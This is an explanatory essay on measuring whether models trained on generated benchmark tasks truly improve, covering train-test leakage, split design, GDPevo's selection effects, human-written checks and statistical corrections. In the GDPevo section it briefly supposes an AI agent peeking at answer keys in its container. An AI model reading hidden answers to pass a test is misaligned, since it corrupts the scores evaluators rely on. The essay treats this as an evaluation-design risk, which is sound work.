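Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe leakage as a misleading relationship that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed their data and is absent from the population their claim is about. They found reports of it in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. One form is dependence between training and test samples. For example, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but tested their model on other images of patients in the training set.

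They add that such dependence is not leakage if the claim is about a population with the same dependence. A company that buys from the same 50 suppliers every year can fairly test its invoice agent on those suppliers. A software firm that wants to sell the agent to other companies needs to test it on new suppliers.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, give a simple formula for this kind of leakage. They built artificial datasets in which many samples share a source, such as a user or a device, and the value to be predicted for a sample from source e is

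y = βᵀx + b_e + noise

Here βᵀx depends on the sample's features, and b_e is a constant specific to the source. A model can estimate b_e by averaging the training samples from that source, which helps on test samples from the same source. This doesn't help with a new source, because the training data contain no information about its b_e. In an invoice test, b_e might represent one supplier's practice of quoting prices with tax included.

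Suppose a pipeline produces one task for each pairing of 50 templates with 50 supplier contracts, or 2,500 tasks. Five generators each write a fifth of the tasks for every template and every contract, and the work is spread evenly over ten months. The developer can hold back 500 tasks in five ways.

| Split by | The 500 test tasks | What a good score shows | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
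| Task | A random fifth | The model has learned the pipeline's tasks in general | Templates, contracts, the generators' style and mistakes |
| Template | All tasks from 10 templates | It can do new kinds of task with familiar contracts | Facts about the contracts, near-copies of a template under another name, style and mistakes |
| Source document | All tasks on 10 contracts | It can apply familiar procedures to new contracts | Templates, style and mistakes |
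| Generator | All tasks by one generator | Its skill does not depend on one generator's style | Templates, contracts, mistakes the generators have in common |
| Date | All tasks from the last two months | It did not memorize these particular tasks | Almost everything else, if the pipeline has not changed |

With the random split, each test task shares its template with about 39 training tasks and its contract with about 39 others. Splitting by template removes the shared templates, but each test task still has 40 training tasks on the same contract. To remove both, the developer must hold out 10 templates and 10 contracts, test only on the 100 tasks that combine them, train on the 1,600 tasks that use neither, and discard the other 800. Stricter splits therefore require more tasks, but a developer can often generate enough to make up for this.

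The split unit matters most when a pipeline makes several tasks from one source. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) turns each recorded sequence of tool calls into an easy, a medium and a hard question, and keeps all three on the same side of the split. If a random tenth of the questions had been held out instead, about 99 percent of the test questions (1 − 0.1²) would have had at least one of the other two questions from the same sequence in training. SKT also splits by source, using a separate pool of skills for its test set.

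A split by generator works best when it also removes closely related models. *LLMTrace* (2025), which trains programs to detect AI-written text, left all of one company's models out of training and then tested on that company's text. The F1 score fell by less than 1.5 percent, so the detectors depended little on the style of a particular model family. Detecting AI text is very different from office work, so this result illustrates the method but isn't evidence about generated tasks.

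Splitting by date is the weakest of the five methods when the same pipeline generates both sets. In *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026), a small model trained on tasks about UPI, India's instant payment system, solved 209 of 225 test tasks generated after the training data was final. Bathla states that this score does not measure how well the model generalises, because the model had trained on the same kinds of task. Splitting by date is more useful for tasks built from news or recent software changes, where later material contains facts that did not exist during training.

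Developers can leak test information whichever split they choose. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent with a hand-written list of synonyms. Five phrases in the list were not in any development or validation question, but they matched all 16 of the test's ambiguous questions. Someone must have written them after seeing the test. The developers deleted the phrases before running the test, but they still decline to call it a clean held-out set.

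### GDPevo's split by combinations of rules

In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) planned how training and test tasks would relate before generating either. Their benchmark covers office work such as customer records, purchasing, finance and court administration. Each of its 24 task groups has one business environment, five training tasks and five test tasks.

For each group, an AI agent breaks the work into small rules specific to one company, such as excluding contacts on a blacklist or giving sponsors priority. A model cannot have learned these rules beforehand. Each training task reveals some of them, and the test tasks recombine them, so a test task may require both the blacklist rule and the sponsor rule even though no training task required both. Programs check each part of the finished work, which makes the grading repeatable.

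During training, the agent studies the five training tasks and writes a skill file, which a new copy of the agent loads for the test. The model's weights do not change. The table shows average test scores with no training tasks and with three kinds of training information.

| Model | No training | Questions only | Scores on its own attempts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.63 | 55.05 | 59.27 | 67.07 |
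| GPT-5.5 | 49.37 | 55.80 | 57.82 | 64.51 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.12 | 50.96 | 55.49 | 60.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 43.58 | 46.17 | 47.15 | 48.79 |

The largest gain is 16.44 points, for Opus 4.8 with correct answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains to rules learned in training, but some of the gain may come from knowing where to find things in the company's database. Agents could explore the database during training, and the test uses the same one. In the "questions only" column, agents that saw no answers or scores still gained between a quarter and half as much as agents that saw the correct answers.

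A small experiment with three groups helps rule out a general benefit from practice. When an agent learned from correct answers in one group and took another group's test, its score fell in five of six cases, by up to 5 points. The gain is specific to the business where the agent trained, which supports the claim that it learned that business's rules or records. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to expect better work at a different company.

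Test tasks that recombine rules can reveal errors that tasks closer to the training set would miss. In the court administration group, DeepSeek's model scored 73.88 when it repeated the training tasks with its skill file. On the test, it scored 39.83 with the file, compared with 48.36 without training. The skill file presented facts about particular cases as general rules. For example, it presented a gap of about 30 days between dates as a standard deadline, although the right deadline depended on the court.

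Zhou and colleagues warn that a gain may come from reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the whole test procedure. If the training and test tasks have nothing in common, the agent has nothing useful to learn for the test, so the lack of a gain does not show that it failed to learn. They therefore advise developers to record which scoring points on the test depend on which training tasks, and what changes between them. They also advise having separate agents write and review the tasks, and keeping answers out of the tested agent's container rather than asking it not to look at them. To check a grader, developers can alter one result at a time and confirm that only the corresponding point is lost.

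### How selection raises GDPevo's gain

GDPevo's average gain is harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues used the gain to choose the task groups. A calibration agent attempted each group's test before and after learning from the correct answers. To pass, a group needed an initial score of roughly 40 to 60 percent, a gain of about 10 to 30 points, and a final score below 80 percent. The pipeline revised failing groups until they passed.

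The rule is sensible for building a benchmark, since a group from which nothing can be learned cannot distinguish good learners from bad ones. But every agent in the pipeline used GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's average gain of 15.14 points is partly a result of selecting groups by this rule. The rule affects other models' gains less directly, although they will often learn from the same groups as GPT-5.5.

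Selection can inflate the measured gain in two ways, the first of which is chance. Suppose every candidate group has a true gain of 5 points, and random variation between runs gives the measured gain a standard deviation of 10 points. About 30 percent of groups would pass the 10-to-30-point rule, with an average measured gain of 16 points. New runs on those groups would average about 5. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting benchmark contamination, warns of the same problem and recommends measuring accuracy on items not used for selection.

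GDPevo probably avoids most of this error. GPT-5.5 scored 80.21 after training on one accepted group, just above the ceiling, which suggests that the published scores come from new runs. But new runs cannot remove the other effect of selection. If half the candidate groups had a true gain of zero and half had a true gain of 20 points, the rule would keep only the second half. Repeating the test would still give a published average of 20, while the average over all candidates would be 10.

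The way the test set was calibrated may also partly explain two of the paper's other conclusions. Learning from correct answers gave the largest gains for all four models, but calibration used the same method. Agents remained far below the 91.6 percent reached by people working with GPT-5.5 and the full training materials, but the rule had rejected groups on which the calibration agent scored 80 or more.

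The selection did not force every model to improve. DeepSeek gained 5.21 points, which is below the acceptance range, so the differences between models are informative. A developer could estimate the average gain from its pipeline by reporting the gain on the first version of every group, including groups later revised or rejected.

### Control experiments

The simplest control is to have a second generator, preferably from another company, write new tasks from the same list of task types, with the same tools and grading standards. If the trained model gained 24 points on the original test but only 14 on the new one, up to 10 points of that gain may depend on the original generator's style, subjects or mistakes. But the new tasks might just be harder, so the developer needs to know how other models do on both tests.

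To check whether a model has learned something specific to its data pipeline, the developer can train a comparison model. It starts from the same untrained model and uses an equal amount of data from another pipeline, with the same task types and worked solutions of similar quality. If both trained models do better on their own pipeline's test than on the other's, each has learned something specific to its pipeline. *LeakScale* (2026) uses this crossed design to study leaked benchmark items, exposing two copies of a model to opposite halves of a benchmark.

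To find out how much of the gain carries over to tasks written by people, the developer compares gains on the generated test with gains on human-written tasks of the same types and similar difficulty. Let G₀ and G₁ be the scores on the generated test before and after training, and H₀ and H₁ the scores on the human-written tasks. The difference-in-differences is

D = (G₁ − G₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

The following invented example includes a comparison model.

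| Model trained on | Generated test | Human-written tasks | Difference in gains (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's tasks | 50 to 74 (+24) | 48 to 57 (+9) | 15 |
| Another pipeline's tasks | 50 to 61 (+11) | 48 to 56 (+8) | 3 |

The model gained 24 points on the generated test, but 15 of them did not carry over. The comparison model also gained 3 points more on the generated test, although it had never trained on that generator's tasks. Any training of this kind evidently raises scores on the generated test a little more. Subtracting those 3 points leaves 12 linked to training on the generator's own tasks.

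Without a comparison model, D is meaningful only if general improvement would raise both scores equally. That is plausible when they start at 50 and 48, but not when they start at 50 and 5, because the same improvement would then add far fewer points to the lower score. D also cannot be used to tell why the gains differ, since the model may have learned templates, the answer format or errors in the key.

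In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result that shows why the cause matters. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to turn engineers' requirements into formulas, such as one stating that a temperature must fall below a limit within ten minutes. They generated most of their data from templates, but people wrote roughly 200 further requirements without templates.

| English requirements, share correct | Trained model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
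|---|---|---|
| Generated test, automatic grading | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Sample of the generated test, graded by people | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Human-written test (English and Chinese) | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The trained model led by 25 points on the generated test and by 1 point on the human-written one. Most of the 25 points came from answer format, rather than from learning the templates or understanding the requirements. The automatic grader had rejected many correct answers from Claude because they were written in a different form. When people graded 100 answers from the generated test and accepted any formula with the right meaning, the lead disappeared, though the sample was too small to rule out a real lead of several points.

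Training results also vary from run to run. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained small models with and without benchmark questions in the training data, using ten random seeds for each condition. In one model, training on the questions raised the advantage on their original wording by an average of 4.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.8 to 10.4. A developer who trained each version once could easily mistake such variation for an effect. LeakScale trained only one copy for each combination of model and subject, so it could not measure this variation.

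If the developer cannot get the model as it was before training, they can use the method in *ConStat* (2024), which estimates the expected score from a group of reference models. Suppose the trained model scores 57 on the human-written tasks, the 70th percentile of the reference models. If the 70th percentile on the generated test is 62 and the trained model scores 74, it has an unexplained advantage of 12 points.

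The reference models must not have trained on either set, and such models are often hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that, in one collection of results for 12 models, none of the models was old enough to be certain it had not trained on the benchmark for 9 of 11 public benchmarks. Finding reference models should be easier with a private pipeline, because other companies' models cannot have trained on tasks that never left the developer.

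### Writing the human check

The human-written tasks need to be new problems rather than rewordings of generated ones. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the published wording of benchmark questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points more than on comparable questions left out of the training, and accuracy on rewordings the models had never seen rose by 19. Comparing the original wording with the rewordings would reveal only the remaining 6 points and miss about three quarters of the effect, though that fraction is a rough estimate, with an interval from 50 to 113 percent.

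Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, the best-known check that uses new problems, to find out whether models had overfitted GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). The same method applies to generated tests, though GSM8K is not one. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. This step and a quality audit left 1,375 problems, and the team kept 1,205 of them so that the sizes of the answers would match GSM8K's.

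Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets. However, both models are so weak at mathematics that their similar scores are little evidence that the sets match.

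Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. Frontier models showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having memorized GSM8K's text, but it had been trained with a reward model built from synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about how to solve GSM8K's problems. If so, the new human-written problems revealed overfitting whose cause a search for copied text would have missed.

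A check on a generated test should differ from GSM1k in one respect: its writers should not see the generated tasks, because they may copy the templates that the check is supposed to avoid. The people who wrote GSM1k's problems saw three GSM8K problems before writing each new one, because the aim was to imitate GSM8K. Writers checking a generated test can work from a description of each task type, the available tools, the required output and some examples of real work. They should match the generated test's proportions of task types, or write enough tasks of each type for the developer to reweight the results.

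To match difficulty, the developer can have a panel of models attempt every task, record the share of models that solve each one, and choose human-written tasks with the same distribution of shares as the generated test. Excess Separability proposes a similar correction. The panel should exclude any model trained on either set, and also the generator, since its own tasks may be unusually easy for it. The scores used for matching should come from different runs than the published results, because choosing tasks by a noisy score would bring back the selection problem.

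Matching makes it easier to tell whether a gain transfers, but it makes the check a poor predictor of performance in use. If real invoices are much harder than generated ones, a matched set will leave out many of the hardest real invoices. The developer should therefore keep the unmatched tasks too, and base any claim about how often the model will succeed on the tasks that best represent real work.

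Finally, the tasks need to stay private. The GSM1k team promised to release the test set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95 percent on it. Testing commercial models meant sending them the problems, so the team also held back a few finished problems that no model had received. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) published 300 agent tasks in *Claw-Eval* and kept a private set made by the same process. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones. This comparison can't show whether the model has learned the authors' style, because both sets share it.

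### Where human-written checks go wrong

Writing test tasks carefully is expensive. Claw-Eval's team designed 250 of its 300 tasks from scratch, had a second author review each task, and tried each one on several frontier models. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, 300 tasks would cost between 60,000 and 600,000 dollars. Human-written sets are therefore usually small, which makes estimates of the difference between two gains very imprecise.

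Authors also repeat themselves. Someone who writes 50 invoice tasks may put the mistake in the tax line in 20 of them, and authors who follow the same instructions may write similar tasks. Claw-Eval used authors with different educational backgrounds and counted repeated scenarios. Its 300 tasks cover 245 distinct scenarios, and the only repeats are deliberate pairs in Chinese and English. A developer can also calculate D separately for each author's tasks. If one author's tasks produce most of the gap, that author's style is probably the cause.

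Human supervision does not guarantee a correct grader either. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 264 of Navital Gym's 321 public tasks in one version and 315 in the next, after Bathla corrected the tasks and graders. This 16-point change is about as large as GDPevo's biggest gain from training. Navital Gym also has 181 private tasks, but its paper reports no scores on them and does not describe how they were made. Its author's company sells private evaluations. Keeping tasks private prevents models from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding this kind of error, so an independent reviewer needs access.

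The most damaging fault today may be authors drafting their tasks with AI. Navital Gym's customer-support tasks include lines in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, that its author drafted with AI assistance and no native speaker had reviewed. That may be acceptable in an ordinary benchmark, but if an author drafts check tasks with the same generator that the check is meant to test, the tasks share its templates and mistakes. The trained model then gains as much on them as on the generated test, and D falls towards zero. The developer would conclude that the training had transferred to human-written work, although the model was never tested on any. Paying authors per finished task makes this more likely, so the developer should explicitly forbid AI drafting, pay for time spent, and ask for notes or earlier drafts that show how each task developed.

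## Correcting a large generated test with a small human-written one

Human-written tasks are expensive and generated ones are almost free, so it would be useful to correct a large generated test with a few human-written tasks. Statisticians have good methods for a similar problem, but generated tasks often violate the assumptions those methods need, and training a model on the generator's tasks makes the violation worse.

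### How many tasks a score needs

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of tasks and p is the share the model passes. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For a model that passes half of 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points and the margin is about 10 points. At the same pass rate, a margin of 5 points requires 385 tasks (1.96² × 0.25/0.05², rounded up).

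A developer can generate 10,000 tasks and get a margin of error of 1 point, but that margin accounts only for chance in which tasks the generator produced. Suppose a model's true score is 50 percent on the generator's tasks and 45 percent on the target tasks. As the developer adds generated tasks, the interval narrows around 50 and becomes less likely to contain 45.

| Generated tasks | Margin (points) | Chance that the interval contains the target score |
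|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | Almost 0% |

A generated test, however large, that is 5 points off is about as inaccurate as an unbiased test of 100 tasks, which has a standard error of 5 points. If it is 34 points off, as in the invoice example at the start, two human-written tasks would be about as accurate.

Mixing generated tasks with human-written ones and treating them alike does not correct the generated test. The review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that analyzing synthetic data as if it were observed can produce biased estimates and invalid conclusions.

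### Correcting a machine grader with human grades

Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining a few expensive measurements with many cheap ones. Suppose a company has 10,100 real customer requests and its agent has attempted all of them. People grade the agent's work on a random 100, and an AI grader grades everything. The estimate of the agent's true score is

ŝ = λ ḡ_N + (ȳ_n − λ ḡ_n)

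Here ȳ_n is the average human grade on the n = 100 requests, ḡ_n is the AI grader's average on the same 100, and ḡ_N is its average on the other N = 10,000. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the AI grader.

Suppose the AI grader passes 70 percent of the 10,000, while on the 100 it passes 72 percent and human graders pass 60 percent. With λ = 1, the estimate is 70 + (60 − 72) = 58, which can also be written as 60 + (70 − 72). By the AI grader's marks, the 100 requests were 2 points easier than the rest, so the estimate is 2 points below the human score. The AI grader's leniency doesn't affect the estimate because it raises both of the grader's averages equally.

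The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the choice of λ affects only its precision. Let ρ be the correlation between human and machine grades on individual tasks, and let σ_y and σ_g be their standard deviations. The best weight and the resulting variance are

λ* = ρσ_y / (σ_g(1 + n/N)) and Var(ŝ) = (σ_y²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N))

When N is much larger than n, the last factor is close to 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls to 51 percent of its original value, so 100 human grades give the same precision as about 196 would without the correction. In the example, the best λ is then about 0.76, the estimate is 58.5, and the margin shrinks from 9.6 to 6.9 points.

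| Correlation with human grades | Variance remaining | 100 human grades do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |

These figures assume ample ungraded tasks. With only 1,000 ungraded tasks and a correlation of 0.7, 100 human grades give an estimate as precise as 180 would alone. If the correlation is zero, λ* is also zero and the estimate equals the human score.

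The method reduces the work of grading tasks but not of writing them, because the 10,000 extra tasks have to be as real as the 100. It suits a company with many customer requests and few people to check the results, but it doesn't help a developer whose main expense is writing tasks that code can grade.

### What the correction saved in practice

In *AutoEval Done Right* (2025), Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method in three settings where they already had all the real labels. In each, they hid most of the labels, made the estimate from the rest, and repeated this for 250 random splits.

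The first test estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the automatic measurement. The second compared seven models that predict how well mutated proteins function, with an eighth model standing in for laboratory results. In both, the correction improved precision about as much as adding 50 percent more labelled data would have. In the protein test, fixing the weight λ at 1 gave worse results than ignoring the machine labels, so tuning λ is important.

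The third test is closest to the evaluation of AI agents. It ranked 20 language models from 16,000 human votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The gain was only 20 to 25 percent with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and 20 to 35 percent across all the judges tested. If the formula for averages roughly holds here, the 20 to 25 percent gain implies a correlation of a little over 0.4.

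Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found even smaller savings. They compared pairs of translation systems on six datasets from an annual competition, using the 25 to 35 automatic metrics available for each dataset. The share of human grades that a metric saves is about ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the human and automatic score differences on individual texts. The best metric would save 15.5 percent of the grades for English to German in 2022, 9.3 percent for Chinese to English in 2022, and 18.6 percent for English to Chinese in 2023. BLEU, an old metric based on shared wording, would save at most 1.3 percent on any of these.

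A metric can rank systems well and still save few human grades. One metric's average scores for the 14 Chinese-to-English systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the human averages, but using it would save only 6 percent of the grades. Averaging over many texts cancels the metric's errors on individual texts, but prediction-powered inference depends on how closely the metric matches human grades on each text. High rank agreement between a generated test and a human-written one is therefore not evidence that the generated test can replace many of the human-written tasks.

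Even these modest savings are worthwhile, because trusting the metric alone is much worse. When Gao and colleagues used only the scores of one AI-based metric, their 95 percent intervals contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time. Adding human grades brought that rate close to 95 percent.

They also found that with only 20 human grades, the standard significance test gave false positives in up to 12.3 percent of simulated comparisons, instead of the intended 5 percent. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to measure how large a gap chance can produce, stayed close to 5 percent. Both systems should also attempt the same tasks, because using different texts for each system raised the variance of human-only comparisons by an average of 16 to 181 percent, depending on the dataset.

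### When the tasks are generated too

These methods correct machine-made grades on real tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) points out that the estimate is unbiased if the unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Generated tasks usually come from a different distribution.

In the invoice example, the model scores 73 on the generated test and 39 on human-written tasks in the proportions users bring them. Suppose code grades both sets without error, and the developer puts 10,000 generated tasks and 100 human-written ones into the formula. With λ = 1, the estimate is 73 + (39 − 39) = 73. The correction is zero because it accounts only for grading errors, and the error here comes from the generated tasks. Tuning λ doesn't help. Human and machine grades agree perfectly on the 100 tasks, so the formula sets λ to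 almost 1 and relies almost entirely on the generated test.

Boyeau and colleagues measured how much a mismatch between labelled and unlabelled images can reduce the coverage of confidence intervals. They oversampled labelled images that resembled one of 1,000 categories and left the unlabelled images unchanged. Intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 90 percent of the time did so 50 percent of the time with 50 labelled images and 16 percent with 500, because the additional labels narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate. Reweighting the labelled images restored coverage to between 91 and 94 percent, but this requires estimating how much more common each kind of image is in one population than in the other. Reweighting also cannot represent real tasks that the generator never produces.

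The developer could instead subtract the model's own gap between the two tests, which gives 73 − (73 − 39) = 39. This is correct, but the 73s cancel, leaving only the human-written score with its full margin of nearly 10 points, so the 10,000 generated tasks contribute nothing.

Generated tasks help only if each one is linked to a real one. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* that samples drawn freely from an imperfect generator carry no statistical guarantee. They have the generator write each synthetic text from a specific real text, so that results on the two are correlated. Their estimator identifies the target quantity from human-labelled real data alone and uses the synthetic texts only to reduce variance. If the synthetic texts are uninformative, the estimate is no worse in large samples than one from the real data.

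They tested this on problems in social science, but a developer could adapt it to a benchmark. The generator would write one variant of each of 10,000 real requests, and people would prepare answer keys for a random 100 of the originals. The model's average on all the variants, minus its average on the variants of those 100, would replace ḡ_N − ḡ_n. An advantage from training on the generator's tasks would cancel, because it raises both averages. But if training lets the model pass nearly every variant, its results on the variants no longer predict which originals it will fail, and the method no longer reduces the number of answer keys people must prepare. The approach also needs thousands of real requests, which a company without customers does not have.

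Another option is GESPI, a method that Simeone and Romano review, which limits the damage from bad synthetic data by letting the user set the largest extra error rate they will accept. Someone who wants 95 percent intervals and accepts 2 extra percentage points of error gets at least 93 percent coverage, however poor the synthetic data. But at that setting, with 100 human-written tasks and a score near 50, even good synthetic data can at best reduce the margin of error from 9.8 points to about 9.1.

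### Learning the gap from earlier models

A developer may have no results on human-written tests for a new model but plenty for older ones. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) use such a history to estimate how wrong the synthetic result tends to be. They use "task" to mean a whole estimation problem, such as finding one model's score, so each earlier model here counts as one task.

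The method assumes that the evaluations, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. The new model's gap between real and generated scores is then equally likely to hold any rank among all the gaps. With 19 earlier models, the new gap has a 1 in 20 chance of being the smallest and the same chance of being the largest, so it lies within the range of the earlier gaps 90 percent of the time. The developer shifts the new model's generated score by the smallest and largest earlier gaps to get a 90 percent interval for its real score, and by the average earlier gap to get a single best estimate.

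More generally, with T earlier models and an allowed error rate α, the interval runs from the gap ranked (T + 1)α/2, rounded down, to the gap ranked (T + 1)(1 − α/2), rounded up. A 95 percent interval needs at least 39 earlier models, and with fewer it is infinitely wide. This interval covers the score the new model would get on a particular human-written test. To cover its score on the whole target population, Tan and Zrnic widen the interval to allow for sampling error in both the new score and the old gaps.

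They tried this wider version on two opinion surveys and on AI models in Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Language models simulated the survey answers, and a model trained to predict human preferences generated the synthetic votes for Arena.

| Quantity estimated | Cases | Intended coverage | Synthetic data treated as real | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings of social and political groups | 33 | 85% | 3% | 97% |
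| Presidential approval in two groups of voters | 48 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Win rates of AI models | 73 | 90% | 19% | 100% |

The correction repairs the coverage, but it sometimes makes the intervals very wide. The median interval for group ratings was almost 30 points wide on a 100-point scale, which is of little use to a pollster. For the AI models, the median width was 6.7 points. With the simpler version it was 3.2 points, and the intervals covered 91.8 percent of the win rates.

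In the Arena experiment, people wrote the prompts and only the votes were synthetic, so the result applies less directly to generated tests. The experiment also calibrated each model against all the others, including later ones, whereas a developer has only earlier models to work from. The survey experiments did include forecasts of later results from earlier data. Tan and Zrnic used gaps from 2016 to correct the group ratings for 2020. In a further test, they used ten earlier survey dates to predict approval on the last two, and all eight intervals were correct.

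The method is most useful when people have to grade every new model's work, or when the old human-written test is no longer usable. If that test is still available and private, and code can grade it, the developer can run the new model on it directly.

### When the new model has trained on the generator's tasks

Tan and Zrnic stress that exchangeability is a substantive requirement, and suggest that it may be a natural assumption for models from the same or a similar family. A model trained on the generator's tasks generally fails this requirement if the earlier models were not. The training can widen the model's gap, so there is no reason to expect that gap to be typical of the earlier models' gaps.

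In this example, 19 earlier models that never trained on the generator's tasks scored 13 to 27 points lower on target tasks than on the generated test, with an average gap of 20 points. The table shows the correction applied to the trained model from the invoice example and to the untrained model it was compared with.

| | Untrained rival | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Generated test | 65 | 73 |
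| Corrected estimate | 45 | 53 |
| 90% interval | 38 to 52 | 46 to 60 |
| True score on target tasks | 45 | 39 |

Subtracting 20 points from both models' scores corrects the rival's score but not the trained model's, whose gap is 34 points. The ranking also stays wrong, because the trained model remains 8 points ahead when it is really 6 points behind.

Smaller effects of training also make the correction unreliable. Suppose the earlier models' gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 points and a standard deviation of 4, and the developer has enough earlier models to estimate both accurately. If training widens a new model's gap by 4 points, a 90 percent interval will contain its true score only 74 percent of the time. This falls to 36 percent if the gap widens by 8 points, and to 3 percent if it widens by 14. Adding more generated tasks or more untrained models would not help,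 and testing the correction on the earlier models would not reveal the problem, because the correction works for them.

The theory allows for some departure from exchangeability, but not this much. Tan and Zrnic prove that coverage falls by at most a penalty, which measures how much the distribution of gaps changes when the new model swaps places with an earlier one. If the trained model's gap is always larger than the others, the penalty pushes the guaranteed coverage below zero, so there is no guarantee.

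Subtracting a gap measured before training can produce a large error. In Gandhi and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B initially scored 8.5 points higher on the pipeline's own tasks than on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After training, it scored 53.3 percent on the pipeline's tasks, so subtracting the old gap predicts 44.8 percent on Terminal-Bench, but the model scored only 3.4 percent. Part of this error arises because Terminal-Bench is much harder, but even assuming an equal gain in log-odds on both sets of tasks predicts 17.6 percent.

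One remedy is to build the history from models that also trained on the generator's tasks. These models would need a similar amount of such training, since more of it could widen the gap further. Tan and Zrnic's method lets the user give more weight to the most similar models, but no model can have a weight above 1. A 90 percent interval needs a total weight of at least 19, and therefore at least 19 models. Few developers are likely to have results on a human-written test for that many comparable models.

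The other remedy is to test the trained model itself on human-written tasks, but how the developer uses the result matters. When some real data is available, Tan and Zrnic suggest computing one interval from it and another from the synthetic data, then keeping only the overlap. For the trained model, a score of 39 on 100 human-written tasks gives a 95 percent interval of 29 to 49. The corrected score on the generated tasks, with the normally distributed gaps above, gives 45 to 61. The overlap, 45 to 49, looks precise but excludes the true score of 39.

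It is safer to check the correction against the human-written score before combining the two. Here the two estimates are 53 and 39, and their difference has a standard error of about 6.3 points. A test at the 5 percent level would detect a true discrepancy of 14 points about 60 percent of the time with 100 human-written tasks and about 84 percent with 385. If the estimates disagree, the developer should drop the correction and report the human-written score with its own margin. If they agree but there are only 100 human-written tasks, the test could still have missed a 14-point discrepancy.
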